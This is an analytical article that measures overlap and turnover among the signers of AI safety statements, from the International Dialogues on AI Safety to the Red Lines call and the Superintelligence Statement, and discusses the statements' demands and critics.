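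The newcomers in Venice were more mixed. Four worked for the hosts, three at the Safe AI Forum and one at the Berggruen Institute. Five were researchers, including Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie of Zhipu. Ong Chen Hui came from Singapore's media and technology regulator. Three others were Mary Robinson; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president; and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee that writes technical standards for AI. The remaining two have no employer listed.

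According to Tsinghua AIR, Cuéllar and Hallensleben, like Robinson, joined the scientists on the second day, so all three probably endorsed a text that others had largely written. They may agree with it just as sincerely, but endorsing a text is different from debating its wording for two days. Without these three, the newcomers' share in Venice would be 12 of 28, or 43%.

The new signers in Shanghai included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the country's industry ministry. Wei Kai directs its AI institute, and Hu Naying works there on AI security and governance. A co-founder of the AI company StepFun also signed, as did two professors from Fudan University and a researcher from each of the meeting's two Shanghai hosts. Another newcomer was Brian Tse, the founder and head of Concordia AI, whose newsletters are among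 the main English sources on the Dialogues.

People from companies signed again less often than the others. Of the six who first signed in Beijing or Venice, only Tian Tian and Bowman did. But counting individuals can miss continuity within a company. Zhipu's chief executive signed in Beijing and its chief scientist in Venice, so the spreadsheet lists two newcomers and no repeat signer, even though a senior person from Zhipu signed two statements in a row.

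The Beijing Academy of AI had one signer at Ditchley, three in Beijing and two in Venice, but none in Shanghai, where two other Chinese institutes were hosts. All six Ditchley signers who never signed again worked outside China. They included a former head of the British government's AI office and an official of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. All four China-based signers at that first meeting signed at least two later statements.

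### Why the same people come back

Repeat signers matter more to the organisers of a standing dialogue than to those of a petition. A petition's organiser gains little from a person's second signature, except perhaps publicity. Each meeting in a dialogue builds on the last, so the organisers need some of the same people to return. The first Dialogue's stated purpose was to build a shared understanding of the risks and lay the foundations for further cooperation, and participants can't do much of either if they never meet again.

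The Beijing signers set out red lines, and the Venice meeting was about how to enforce them. The Venice signers asked developers to show that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". It made sense to include the people who had drawn those lines. The 15 newcomers in Venice were therefore putting their names to an agenda from an earlier text that they had not signed.

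The organisers also gain trust when people return, as Guest and colleagues expected. As Gardels recalls, the Pugwash conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, after nearly four decades of such meetings.

So high repetition in this series is poor evidence of a clique. Fu, Xue and the AI ethicist Zeng Yi joined the Venice discussions remotely, and Bengio took part in Shanghai remotely before signing there, according to Huanqiu's *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (2025). Signing again remotely takes very little effort for someone who already knows the group and agrees with it.

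By the same reasoning, repetition is poor evidence of growing conviction. A participant who attended but refused to sign would be better evidence, because that would show that signing was a real choice, but the lists don't record refusals. Of the 47 people who signed before Shanghai, 19 did not sign again at any of the four meetings. Some may have disagreed with a later text or been busy, but for many the most likely explanation is that nobody invited them.

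### London as a test

The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Trager directs, co-hosted the fifth Dialogue at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. In the text of its report on the meeting, Tsinghua University names four of the signers: Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell, the four founders. At least Yao, Bengio and Russell have therefore signed all five statements, and Zhang has too if he signed in Venice.

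The newcomers' share can't be estimated from four founders, but the earlier meetings give a prediction to check against the full list. So far, 58 people count as earlier signers. If London had 32 signers, as Shanghai did, 11 newcomers would match Shanghai's 34%, and fewer would mean the share was still falling. The pattern of hosting also suggests that most newcomers should come from outside China, and that most of the signers who travelled from China should have signed before. If the Chinese signers were largely new and the British and American ones had largely signed before, that would count against the hosting explanation.

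The London Declaration complicates the test because its subject is different. Earlier Dialogues dealt mainly with systems that might escape human control, while this one is about people who misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Its signers expected that, within a year, criminals or terrorists with few resources would gain some hacking abilities previously limited to states. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these into a legal compact. They also wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

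Organisers who choose such a subject have good reason to invite specialists in computer security and biology, few of whom had signed before. A higher share of newcomers in London could therefore reflect only the change of subject. If those specialists also signed at a later meeting on a different risk, that would be stronger evidence that the pool of signers had widened.

The declaration's wording treats the signers as one continuing group. Near the end they write, "We have warned of exactly this dynamic", referring to AI advancing faster than the world could prepare for it. Bengio and Yao had given such warnings, but anyone who signed for the first time in London was claiming a part in warnings that other people had given.

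## Measuring overlap between the different statements

Of the 58 people who signed at one of the first four Dialogues, 17 also signed the extinction statement and 22 signed the Red Lines call. Thirteen signed both. Whether these overlaps are large depends on the size of the lists, and there is more than one reasonable way to adjust for size.

### Two measures and two directions

Take two lists, A and B. Write |A| for the number of names on A, A ∩ B for the names on both lists, and A ∪ B for all the distinct names on either. Two measures are common:

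Overlap coefficient = |A ∩ B| ÷ (the smaller of |A| and |B|)

Jaccard index = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|, where |A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|

The overlap coefficient and the Jaccard index both range from 0, when two lists share no signers, to 1. The overlap coefficient is 1 when the longer list contains everyone on the shorter one, but the Jaccard index is 1 only if the two lists are identical.

A copy of the Center for AI Safety's list from October 2024 has about 690 signers of the extinction statement. That list shares 17 names with the Dialogues' list of 58, so the overlap coefficient is 17 ÷ 58, or 29%. The two lists have 731 distinct names, so the Jaccard index is 17 ÷ 731, or about 2%. The two measures suggest very different degrees of connection between the groups.

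The Jaccard index could have reached only 58 ÷ 690, or 8%, even if all 58 Dialogue signers had signed the extinction statement. When one list is much longer than the other, a low Jaccard index mostly reflects the difference in length. The overlap coefficient has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the length of the longer list. It would still be 29% if the extinction statement had 690,000 signers, including the same 17 Dialogue signers.

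The overlap percentage also depends on which group is the denominator. The 17 people who signed both the extinction statement and a statement at a Dialogue make up 29% of the Dialogue signers but only 2.5% of the 690 extinction statement signers. A journalist could accurately report that nearly a third of the Dialogue signers signed the extinction statement, or that more than 97% of the extinction statement's signers never signed at a Dialogue. It is therefore best to report both shares with the raw count.

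The table gives the main comparisons. The Global Call for AI Red Lines has 65 featured signers on its main page, 227 more under the heading "Initial Signatories", and about 450 others. "Prominent" signers here are the 292 people in the first two groups.

| Lists compared | Lengths | Shared names | Overlap coefficient | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues and extinction statement | 58 and about 690 | 17 | 29% | 2% |
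| Dialogues and Red Lines, featured | 58 and 65 | 13 | 22% | 12% |
| Dialogues and Red Lines, all signers | 58 and about 740 | 22 | 38% | 3% |
| Extinction statement and Red Lines, featured | about 690 and 65 | 20 | 31% | 3% |
| Extinction statement and Red Lines, prominent | about 690 and 292 | 82 | 28% | 9% |
| Extinction statement and Red Lines, all signers | about 690 and about 740 | 93 | 13% | 7% |

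The two measures often give different results for which lists are closer. The Dialogues are closer to the extinction statement than to the featured Red Lines signers by the overlap coefficient, but about five times closer to the featured signers by the Jaccard index, only because the Dialogues and featured-signer lists are nearly the same length.

The overlap coefficient measures a different share in the last row than in the two rows above it. In those two rows, the Red Lines list is the shorter one, so the coefficient is the share of Red Lines signers who had signed in 2023. In the last row, the extinction statement is slightly shorter, so the coefficient is the share of 2023 signers who later signed the Red Lines call. The two shares are almost equal here, at 13.5% and 12.6%, but with other lists the change could badly mislead a reader.

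These counts are minimums, because the copy of the extinction statement omits the names hidden behind a "show more" button. They also leave out one doubtful match. A Michal Kosinski who taught psychology at Stanford signed the extinction statement, and a Michal Kosinski at the Warsaw School of Economics signed the Red Lines call. If they are the same person, the last two counts rise to 83 and 94.

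### Where the Dialogue signers went

The extinction statement came out five months before the first Dialogue, and the people at Ditchley drew heavily on its signers. Nine of the 19 are on it, or 47%. Among the 39 people who joined the Dialogues at the three later meetings, only eight are, or 21%. (The statement stayed open for signatures, so a few of the 17 may have signed it after attending a Dialogue.)

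Most of that decline comes from who was joining the Dialogues. Three of the 25 Dialogue signers based in China also signed the extinction statement (Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Brian Tse), compared with 14 of the 33 based elsewhere. By the time of the Red Lines call, the Chinese number had risen to seven with the addition of Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Tang Jie and Huang Tiejun, all of whom had signed a Dialogue statement first. This is consistent with the Dialogues having led Chinese experts to sign global appeals, but four people are too few to prove it, and Yao's name may already have been on the 2023 list, below the button.

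Dialogue signers who also signed the extinction statement were more likely to sign the Red Lines call. Of these 17 people, 13 signed it (76%), compared with 9 of the other 41 Dialogue signers (22%).

Frequent attendance at the Dialogues shows a similar pattern. Of the 14 people who signed at three or four of the meetings, 10 (71%) signed the Red Lines call, compared with 12 of the 44 (27%) who signed at one or two. Stronger conviction could explain this difference, but so could being easier to contact. The Red Lines organisers could easily reach the regulars, since Stuart Russell founded one of the three convening organisations.

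All four founders of the Dialogues are among the 65 featured Red Lines signers. Dialogue signers make up 3% of everyone who signed the call but 20% of the people on its main page. A visitor who reads only the main page will therefore overestimate how much of the support came from the Dialogues.

### The repeat signers by name

The first 13 people in the next table signed the extinction statement, the Red Lines call and a statement at a Dialogue. The last two, Yao and Mary Robinson, are not among the roughly 690 names on the extinction statement but are on the other three kinds of list. "Featured" means the person is on the Red Lines main page.

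| Signer | Dialogues | Extinction statement | Red Lines call | Superintelligence Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | All four | Yes | Featured | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | All four | Yes | Featured | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Yes | Featured | Yes |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Ditchley, Beijing, Shanghai; Venice disputed | Yes | Featured | Yes |
| Gillian Hadfield | All four | Yes | Featured | Unconfirmed |
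| Zeng Yi | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice | Yes | Featured | Unconfirmed |
| Robert Trager | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Yes | Featured | Unconfirmed |
| Dawn Song | Ditchley, Beijing; Venice disputed | Yes | Featured | Unconfirmed |
| Max Tegmark | Ditchley, Shanghai | Yes | Featured | Unconfirmed |
| Dan Hendrycks | Shanghai | Yes | Featured | Unconfirmed |
| Brian Tse | Shanghai | Yes | Initial | Unconfirmed |
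| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Shanghai | Yes | Initial | Unconfirmed |
| Toby Ord | Beijing | Yes | Initial | Unconfirmed |
| Andrew Yao | All four | Not found | Featured | Yes |
| Mary Robinson | Venice | Not found | Featured | Yes |

Hardin's launch release confirms that Bengio, Russell, Hinton and Robinson signed the Superintelligence Statement, and the Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Yao and Zhang. Coverage concentrated on the most famous signers, so people marked "unconfirmed" may still have signed. Tegmark probably did, since he leads the institute that convened the statement and argued for it in public, but neither fact confirms that he signed.

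At least four people signed all four kinds of statement: Bengio, Russell, Hinton and Zhang. The total would rise to 13 if all nine unconfirmed people also signed, and to 14 if Yao signed in 2023 as well. The core therefore has between four and 14 members, unless the extinction list includes other Dialogue signers who have not been identified.

All four founders of the Dialogues signed both the Red Lines call and the Superintelligence Statement, which came out a month apart. This is the best single piece of evidence for the network reading, although it concerns only four people. One of the founders, Yao, would still fall outside the core if it included only people who had signed all four kinds of statement.

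The table lists six confirmed Dialogue signers who also signed the Superintelligence Statement, and there is probably a seventh. The Future of Life Institute listed an AI company executive called Peng Zhang among the statement's signers. He is probably Zhang Peng of Zhipu, who signed in Beijing in 2024. The true overlap may be much higher.

At least three people signed the extinction statement, the Red Lines call and the Superintelligence Statement but never signed at a Dialogue. They are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology; and Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, Mowshowitz's account of the Superintelligence Statement's launch, includes comments from all three. With Bengio, Russell, Hinton and Zhang, they bring the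 number of people known to have signed all three mass statements to seven.

Others skipped a statement, such as Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, and the musician Grimes, who signed in 2023 and signed the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025 but do not appear on the Red Lines list. Comparing only consecutive statements would count both as newcomers in October 2025, so each new list has to be checked against every earlier one.

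### How the choice of list changes the answer

The Red Lines call shows that a count can vary widely even when the statement being studied stays the same. The next table divides the call's signers into three separate groups. Here, a newcomer is someone who did not sign the extinction statement and does not appear on any Dialogue list.

| Red Lines signers | Number | On the extinction statement | On a Dialogue list | Newcomers |
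|---|---|---|---|---|
| Featured | 65 | 20 (31%) | 13 (20%) | 42 (65%) |
| Other initial signers | 227 | 62 (27%) | 8 (4%) | 160 (70%) |
| Everyone else | About 450 | 11 (2%) | 1 (under 1%) | About 97% |
| All signers | About 740 | 93 (13%) | 22 (3%) | About 86% |

More than a third of the signers featured on the main page had signed an earlier statement. The share was slightly lower among the other initial signers and about 3% among those who signed later. Across the whole list, it was about one in seven. Someone could therefore use the main page to argue that the same people keep signing, or the whole list to argue that the movement is growing.

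The jump occurs because the initial signers include many AI researchers and heads of AI safety organisations, the people whose signatures the Center for AI Safety had collected in 2023, while the longer list contains teachers, students, consultants and lawyers from many countries. Their signatures show that the call reached new people. But they were never likely to be on the extinction statement, so their absence from it is weak evidence that expert opinion has broadened.

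The two-thirds figure for the featured signers is fairly reliable. Three of the 65 are labelled as organisers, two of whom had signed the extinction statement. Without those three, 18 of 62 featured signers, or 29%, had signed it. Missing names are a bigger worry, because some of the 45 featured people who seem absent from the extinction statement could be listed below the button. At least 13 of them would have to be there for at least half the featured signers to have signed in 2023. This is unlikely, because the 2023 list runs roughly from the most famous signers to the least, and the featured people who seem to be missing include six Nobel laureates in science or economics and several former heads of government.

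Of the 690 or so people who signed the 2023 extinction statement, 93 (13%) are on the Red Lines list. The other 87% did not necessarily change their minds. Some may have thought an international agreement unwise, and others may never have heard of the call. Nobody has published a list of who was invited. Mowshowitz suggested asking the 2023 signers to reaffirm the original sentence. That would be a much better test of whether they still agree with it than comparing the signers of two different texts.

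A similar problem affects the Superintelligence Statement. Hardin's release names 25 signers besides the institute's own leaders. Bengio, Hinton and Russell had signed both the extinction statement and the Red Lines call. Robinson, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, the actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had signed only the Red Lines call. Mark Beall is probably the former Pentagon official of that name who signed the extinction statement. If he is, 17 of the 25 (68%) are newcomers, close to the share among the featured Red Lines signers.

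The ten names that Mowshowitz found at the top of the statement's front page give almost the same result. Bengio, Hinton and Russell had signed before, and the other seven do not appear on any of the earlier lists compared here. But these are tiny samples, and the institute chose which names to display.

The number of newcomers also depends on which earlier statements the comparison includes. Adding the March 2023 pause letter could turn some of these newcomers into repeat signers, but not the reverse.

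The Dialogues, the extinction statement and the Red Lines call have about 1,370 distinct signers between them. Even if all of them had signed the Superintelligence Statement, they would account for only about 1% of its 134,015 signatures, and newcomers for the other 99%. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the Superintelligence Statement's signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. It based this on the kinds of people who had signed, such as religious leaders and politicians from the left and right, which is better evidence of breadth than the number of signatures.

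### What the two readings leave out

Whether the Red Lines signers look like "the same people" or "mostly new people" depends on which list the count starts from. Of the 58 Dialogue signers, 22 (38%) also signed the Red Lines call, and the regulars were especially likely to. But those 22 are only about 3% of the call's 740 signers, 86% of whom are on none of the earlier lists.

The pooled lists contain roughly 1,370 people. If the Dialogues count as one statement, 106 of these people, or about 8%, signed at least two of the three statements, and only 13 signed all three.

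Surprisingly, 80 of the 106 repeat signers signed both the extinction statement and the Red Lines call but never signed at any of the first four Dialogues. They include Peter Norvig, co-author with Russell of a standard AI textbook, Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Moshe Vardi. So even if the Dialogues draw on a small group, that group makes up only about a quarter of the repeat signers. The rest may belong to a wider circle of AI researchers and safety organisations that any convener would think to ask. Judging whether 93 shared names is more than fame and chance would produce requires a baseline.

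### What published studies have measured

Nobody seems to have published a count of co-signing across these statements. The closest studies are about why people sign and who writes papers together.

*Why They're Worried* (2023) reports a three-week survey of early signers of the pause letter. The researchers first asked why they had signed, because people commonly assume that a signature expresses full belief in the text. They thought it almost certain that some of the letter's 50,000 signers did not firmly believe in existential risk from AI, including some of the first few hundred experts, whom the Future of Life Institute had asked personally. People who signed two statements may therefore have had different reasons each time. Someone could sign the extinction statement out of fear of losing control of AI, and the Red Lines call out of concern about surveillance.

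*What holds AI safety together?* maps co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers. Two people are linked if they wrote a paper together. Each link from a paper with n authors has a weight of 1 ÷ √(n − 1), so papers with more authors create weaker links. More than 95% of the authors were in a single connected group, meaning that a chain of shared papers linked any two of them.

The study also measured betweenness centrality, which is how often a person lies on the shortest chains between other people. Authors with more than one affiliation made up less than 10% of the total but over 60% of the top quarter for betweenness. The field seems to depend on a few people who work in several places. Signers such as Tegmark, who has both a university post and an institute that convenes statements, may play the same role among the statements, but nobody has tested this.

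The method does not transfer easily to signatures. Co-authors have usually worked together, but signers of the extinction statement may never have heard of each other. If every signer is linked to everyone else on the same list, one shared name connects two whole lists. All 1,370 signers would then be in one connected group, which would be almost no evidence of how well they knew each other.

The weighting would also favor large statements. Under the study's formula, a signer of the extinction statement would have 689 weak links with a combined weight of about 26. A Ditchley signer would have 18 stronger links with a combined weight of only about 4, despite having spent several days with the other participants in a country house. Using 1 ÷ (n − 1) instead would give every signature the same total weight, which seems fairer, but a list of names still can't show who talked to whom.

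A simple remedy is to ignore pairs of people who share only one statement. Again counting the Dialogues as one statement, about 508,000 pairs of signers share at least one, but only about 4,500 of those pairs, or less than 1%, share two. These are the pairs worth checking for joint papers, shared employers and common funders.

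## Who joined and who stayed away as the demands grew stronger

Some signatures commit the signer to more than others, which a count of names doesn't show. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave up very little in 2023 by agreeing that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Signing the Superintelligence Statement would have meant asking governments to forbid something his company was trying to build. A person can therefore sign one statement and not the next without having changed their mind about the danger.

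### From a priority to a prohibition

| Statement | Specific limits | Who would enforce them | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | None | Nobody | None |
| Dialogue in Beijing, 2024 | Five red lines | National regulators, cooperating internationally | None |
| Red Lines call, 2025 | None | Parties to an international agreement | End of 2026 |
| Superintelligence Statement, 2025 | No superintelligence until two conditions are met | Not stated | None |

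The demands grew stronger between 2023 and 2025, but not in every respect. The Beijing signers specified which behaviour they wanted to stop but set no date. The Red Lines signers set a date and asked for robust enforcement, but left the choice of red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives ten examples of possible red lines, six about how people use AI and four about what systems can do, and endorses none of them. Someone who fears autonomous weapons and someone who fears self-copying systems can both sign without agreeing on a single line. The Beijing statement therefore committed its signers to more on this point than the Red Lines call did 18 months later.

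The trend toward stronger demands also depends on whether the series begins with the pause letter of March 2023. Mowshowitz ranks the Superintelligence Statement's demands between those of that letter and the extinction statement, because it calls for more than making the risk a priority but would leave ordinary AI development alone. If the series begins with the pause letter, the demands weakened sharply within two months and then grew stronger again, though not to the level of that letter.

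Even the signers of the Superintelligence Statement described it differently. Max Tegmark, whose institute organized it, said that experts wanted a ban. Stuart Russell, in a comment Hardin published in the same release, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. If two people this close to the text read it differently, an actor or a bishop who signed may have had either reading in mind.

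People can agree that a risk exists without agreeing on a remedy, or support a remedy without agreeing about the risk. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk but is not on the Red Lines list, which proposes a remedy. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a prohibition, but his published comment was about AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertising, and it did not mention extinction. The statement's introduction lists job losses, lost freedoms and national security alongside extinction, so it covers both signers who worry about extinction and those with other concerns. The 2023 and 2025 lists therefore do not measure the same opinion.

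### Company leaders and their staff

The best-known company leaders on the 2023 list were Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three is among the roughly 740 signers of the Red Lines call.

There is indirect but fairly strong evidence that no serving head of a leading AI company signed the Superintelligence Statement. When the Future of Life Institute told its newsletter readers which AI company executives had signed, it named Emad Mostaque, formerly of Stability AI, and Peng Zhang. It would very likely have named Altman or Hassabis instead if either had signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon and Hinton, but a serving head of a leading AI company would have been bigger news than any of them.

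Other executives were also missing from the Red Lines list. At least 12 people who were then founders or top executives of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence in 2023, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Of the 12, only Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, is on the Red Lines list.

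Their employees were more willing. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists 33 people from the three companies: 18 from Google DeepMind, nine from Anthropic and six from OpenAI. Another 14 worked elsewhere at Google. The organisers featured four of the 33 on their main page:

- Zaremba
- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist
- Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer
- Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, who invented an influential method for generating images

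Zaremba and Goodfellow had also signed in 2023.

These signatures deserve some weight because people who work on the most capable systems were asking for outside limits on their own employers. But the signers are not a representative sample of opinion at the three companies. The 33 are a tiny fraction of the companies' combined workforce, and at least seven gave job titles in safety, alignment or security, so their work already involved these risks.

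None of the three companies endorsed the Global Call for AI Red Lines as an organisation. The Chinese developer Z.ai did, and it is the only well-known maker of large language models among the about 90 organisations that signed.

It is unclear why the American and British leaders stayed away, but they may object to a treaty rather than to limits. The Red Lines organisers point out that OpenAI's safety framework includes a promise to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has adequate safeguards. Unlike an international agreement, such a rule can be rewritten by the company that wrote it.

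Perhaps, too, nobody asked them, but that better explains their absence from the invitation-only Dialogues than from the two 2025 statements, which accept signatures through a web form. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei must have heard of both statements and could have signed either at any time after launch. Their absence is mild evidence that they were unwilling to sign, though a little-known engineer's absence would be almost no evidence of that.

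Amodei did sign a later call for action, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In July 2026 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to help build tools that could slow the automated development of AI. It had 1,134 signers on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to the list reproduced by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher total. Pachocki also signed, as did John Schulman, who had signed the extinction statement as a co-founder of OpenAI and was now chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

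More than 1,000 company employees supported some kind of remedy ten months after only 33 from the three main companies had signed the Red Lines call. Opinion inside the companies may have shifted, but the two requests also differed. The employees' letter asked for a brake to be built, which doesn't commit anyone to using it, and a letter that circulates among colleagues reaches more of them than a campaign by outside organisations. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 were anonymous, so they can't be counted as either repeat signers or newcomers.

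Mustafa Suleyman signed the extinction statement as head of the start-up Inflection AI. In November 2025, two weeks after the launch of the Superintelligence Statement, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that he was leading a new superintelligence team at Microsoft. The following month, in an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised that Microsoft would not continue with a system that might "run away from us". His promise is close to the first condition in the Superintelligence Statement, but Microsoft would decide for itself when the danger was too great, whereas the signers wanted broad scientific consensus.

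### What each group of newcomers added

Among newcomers, an AI researcher can add technical judgment about whether the danger is real, a former president or party strategist can show that the demand has political support, and a pop star can bring attention. The next table counts people from groups that had few signers in 2023. The Red Lines column covers the 292 prominent signers, except for legislators, who are counted from the whole list. The Superintelligence column mostly covers the 25 people named in the launch release. Some people belong in two rows.

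| Group | Red Lines call | Superintelligence Statement | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates outside AI | 10 | 4 | Prestige, expertise in related fields |
| Former heads of state or government | 4 | 1 | Political support |
| Sitting legislators | 13 | At least 1 | Political support, knowledge of AI law |
| Religious leaders | 0 | 3 | Political support, publicity |
| American conservative media figures | 0 | 2 | Political support, publicity |
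| Actors, musicians and royals | 1 | 5 | Publicity |
| People based in China | 9 | 2 or 3 | Technical judgment, political support |
| People based in Africa, Latin America or South Asia | About 15 | 0 | Political support |

The two statements of 2025 broadened the range of signers in different ways. The Red Lines organisers recruited diplomats, European legislators and civil society groups from many countries, while the Future of Life Institute recruited people from across American politics and culture.

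The Red Lines organisers claim 15 Nobel and Turing laureates, but their main page lists that many only if the count includes three people who accepted or shared in peace prizes won by organisations. One of the three, Ahmet Üzümcü, used to run the international body that oversees the destruction of chemical weapons, so he knows how inspectors verify a ban. Jennifer Doudna, who co-developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR, can judge some of the claims about engineered pandemics. Neither has special knowledge of whether an AI system could escape human control. The Future of Life Institute reported eight Nobel laureates for the Superintelligence Statement, up from five at launch. Hinton was the only AI scientist among the first five.

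**Former leaders.** A former prime minister of Nepal and a former president of Estonia had signed the extinction statement, but neither signed the Red Lines call in 2025. Four other former leaders did: Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, Mary Robinson of Ireland, Francisco Sagasti of Peru and Enrico Letta of Italy. Santos chairs the Elders, a small group to which Robinson also belongs.

The 13 legislators are probably more useful to the campaign than the former leaders, because they can still vote. Eight sit in the European Parliament, and at least four of those are Greens. Brando Benifei helped steer the EU's AI Act through that parliament, and Scott Wiener wrote California's AI safety legislation, so both had experience turning a demand into law. No member of the United States Congress signed the Red Lines call. The institute counted seven former members, from both parties, among the Superintelligence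 Statement's signers, and Mowshowitz quotes a sitting member, Don Beyer, as another signer.

**Religious and political figures from the United States.** The three religious leaders in Hardin's release are the evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. Besides Bannon and Susan Rice, the political signers included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Mike Mullen, the top US military officer under George W. Bush and Obama. These people seem unlikely to meet at the same conferences, which supports the reading that the range of signers broadened, although a single convener used all of them to reach the public.

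Their lack of technical knowledge matters less than it may seem. A pastor has no special expertise on whether scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. But his view on whether the public supports it is worth as much as a computer scientist's, and he may know better what his congregation would accept.

None of the 17 apparent newcomers named in the release for the Superintelligence launch is an AI researcher. Lesser-known researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, but the Future of Life Institute did not say how many.

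**China.** Eight of the nine prominent Red Lines signers based in China had already signed the extinction statement or a text at one of the Dialogues. Only Liang Zheng, who helps run Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, seems to be new. The two or three known China-based signers of the Superintelligence Statement had also signed at the Dialogues. The network reading fits this group better than any other in the table. The nine Red Lines signers include some of the country's leading AI scientists, and four Chinese organisations also endorsed the call: the Beijing Academy of AI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai.

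**Africa, Latin America and South Asia.** Roughly half of humanity lives in these regions, but only about 15 of the 292 prominent Red Lines signers, or 5%, worked there: eight in Africa, five in Latin America and two in South Asia. They include a judge of Senegal's supreme court, an adviser to Nigeria's education minister and the head of a Tanzanian digital rights organisation. The longer list includes more, from Morocco, the Gambia, Nepal and elsewhere. Most work on media freedom, education, child safety or law, so their signatures add evidence of political support in countries whose votes would count in a UN negotiation.

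Celebrity signers such as Prince Harry, Meghan, Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am and Stephen Fry mainly bring publicity, and judging by the headlines, they succeeded. Team Human's 2026 campaign, *#TeamHuman*, pursued publicity more directly. It asks people to join online creators with a combined 300 million subscribers in calling for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the Center for AI Safety delivers the signatures to lawmakers. The creators may influence legislators who care how many constituents support a slowdown, but their names don't help legislators judge whether the danger is real.

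### Why some people refused

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejected the warnings. In May 2023 he wrote on Twitter that the most common reaction of AI researchers to these prophecies of doom was "face palming". He argued that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist, and that it was premature to discuss making it safe before anyone had a basic design for a system as capable as a dog. That last argument has weakened as systems have improved. LeCun objected to the claim of risk itself, so a softer remedy would not have won him over, and he is not on the Red Lines list either.

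Other critics accept that AI does serious harm but think that talk of extinction distracts from it. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, answered the pause letter within days. They wrote that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from the people and corporations deploying it. They wanted those companies regulated, with more transparency and an end to exploitative labour practices. In October 2025, The Decoder still described deep divides in the field.

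This second objection depends on the wording of a statement. A critic who would never sign a sentence about extinction might sign a text about surveillance, children and autonomous weapons, which are among the examples in the Red Lines call. Kate Crawford, known for her research on AI's harms to workers and the environment, is one of its featured signers. The organisers may have learned to write for people like her, and her signature is not evidence that she had come to fear extinction.

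The main objection to the Superintelligence Statement concerned the remedy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it counterproductive and silly. His argument, as Mowshowitz reported it, had three steps:

1. A ban in a single country would fail, because someone elsewhere would build superintelligence as soon as it became possible.
2. An effective ban would therefore need a global body to enforce it.
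3. Such a body would have almost unchecked power, which might be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

Ball said that a specific policy with these features "would not feel nice to sign". He objected most to the condition that development must wait until it is known to be safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet about a text that simply rejected superintelligence forever. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's argument and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

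The blogger Scott Alexander replied that vague statements of intent are useful because they establish that many people care, and those people can then work out a plan. Tegmark compared the prohibition to the ban on child labour, which campaigners wanted long before anyone had settled the legal definition of a child. Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised by Ball's complaint because he supposed the drafters had added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

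Ball is more persuasive on enforcement, since nobody in the exchange explained who would enforce the prohibition. But his objection does not address how dangerous superintelligence would be, and a survey that recorded only that he didn't sign would group him with LeCun.

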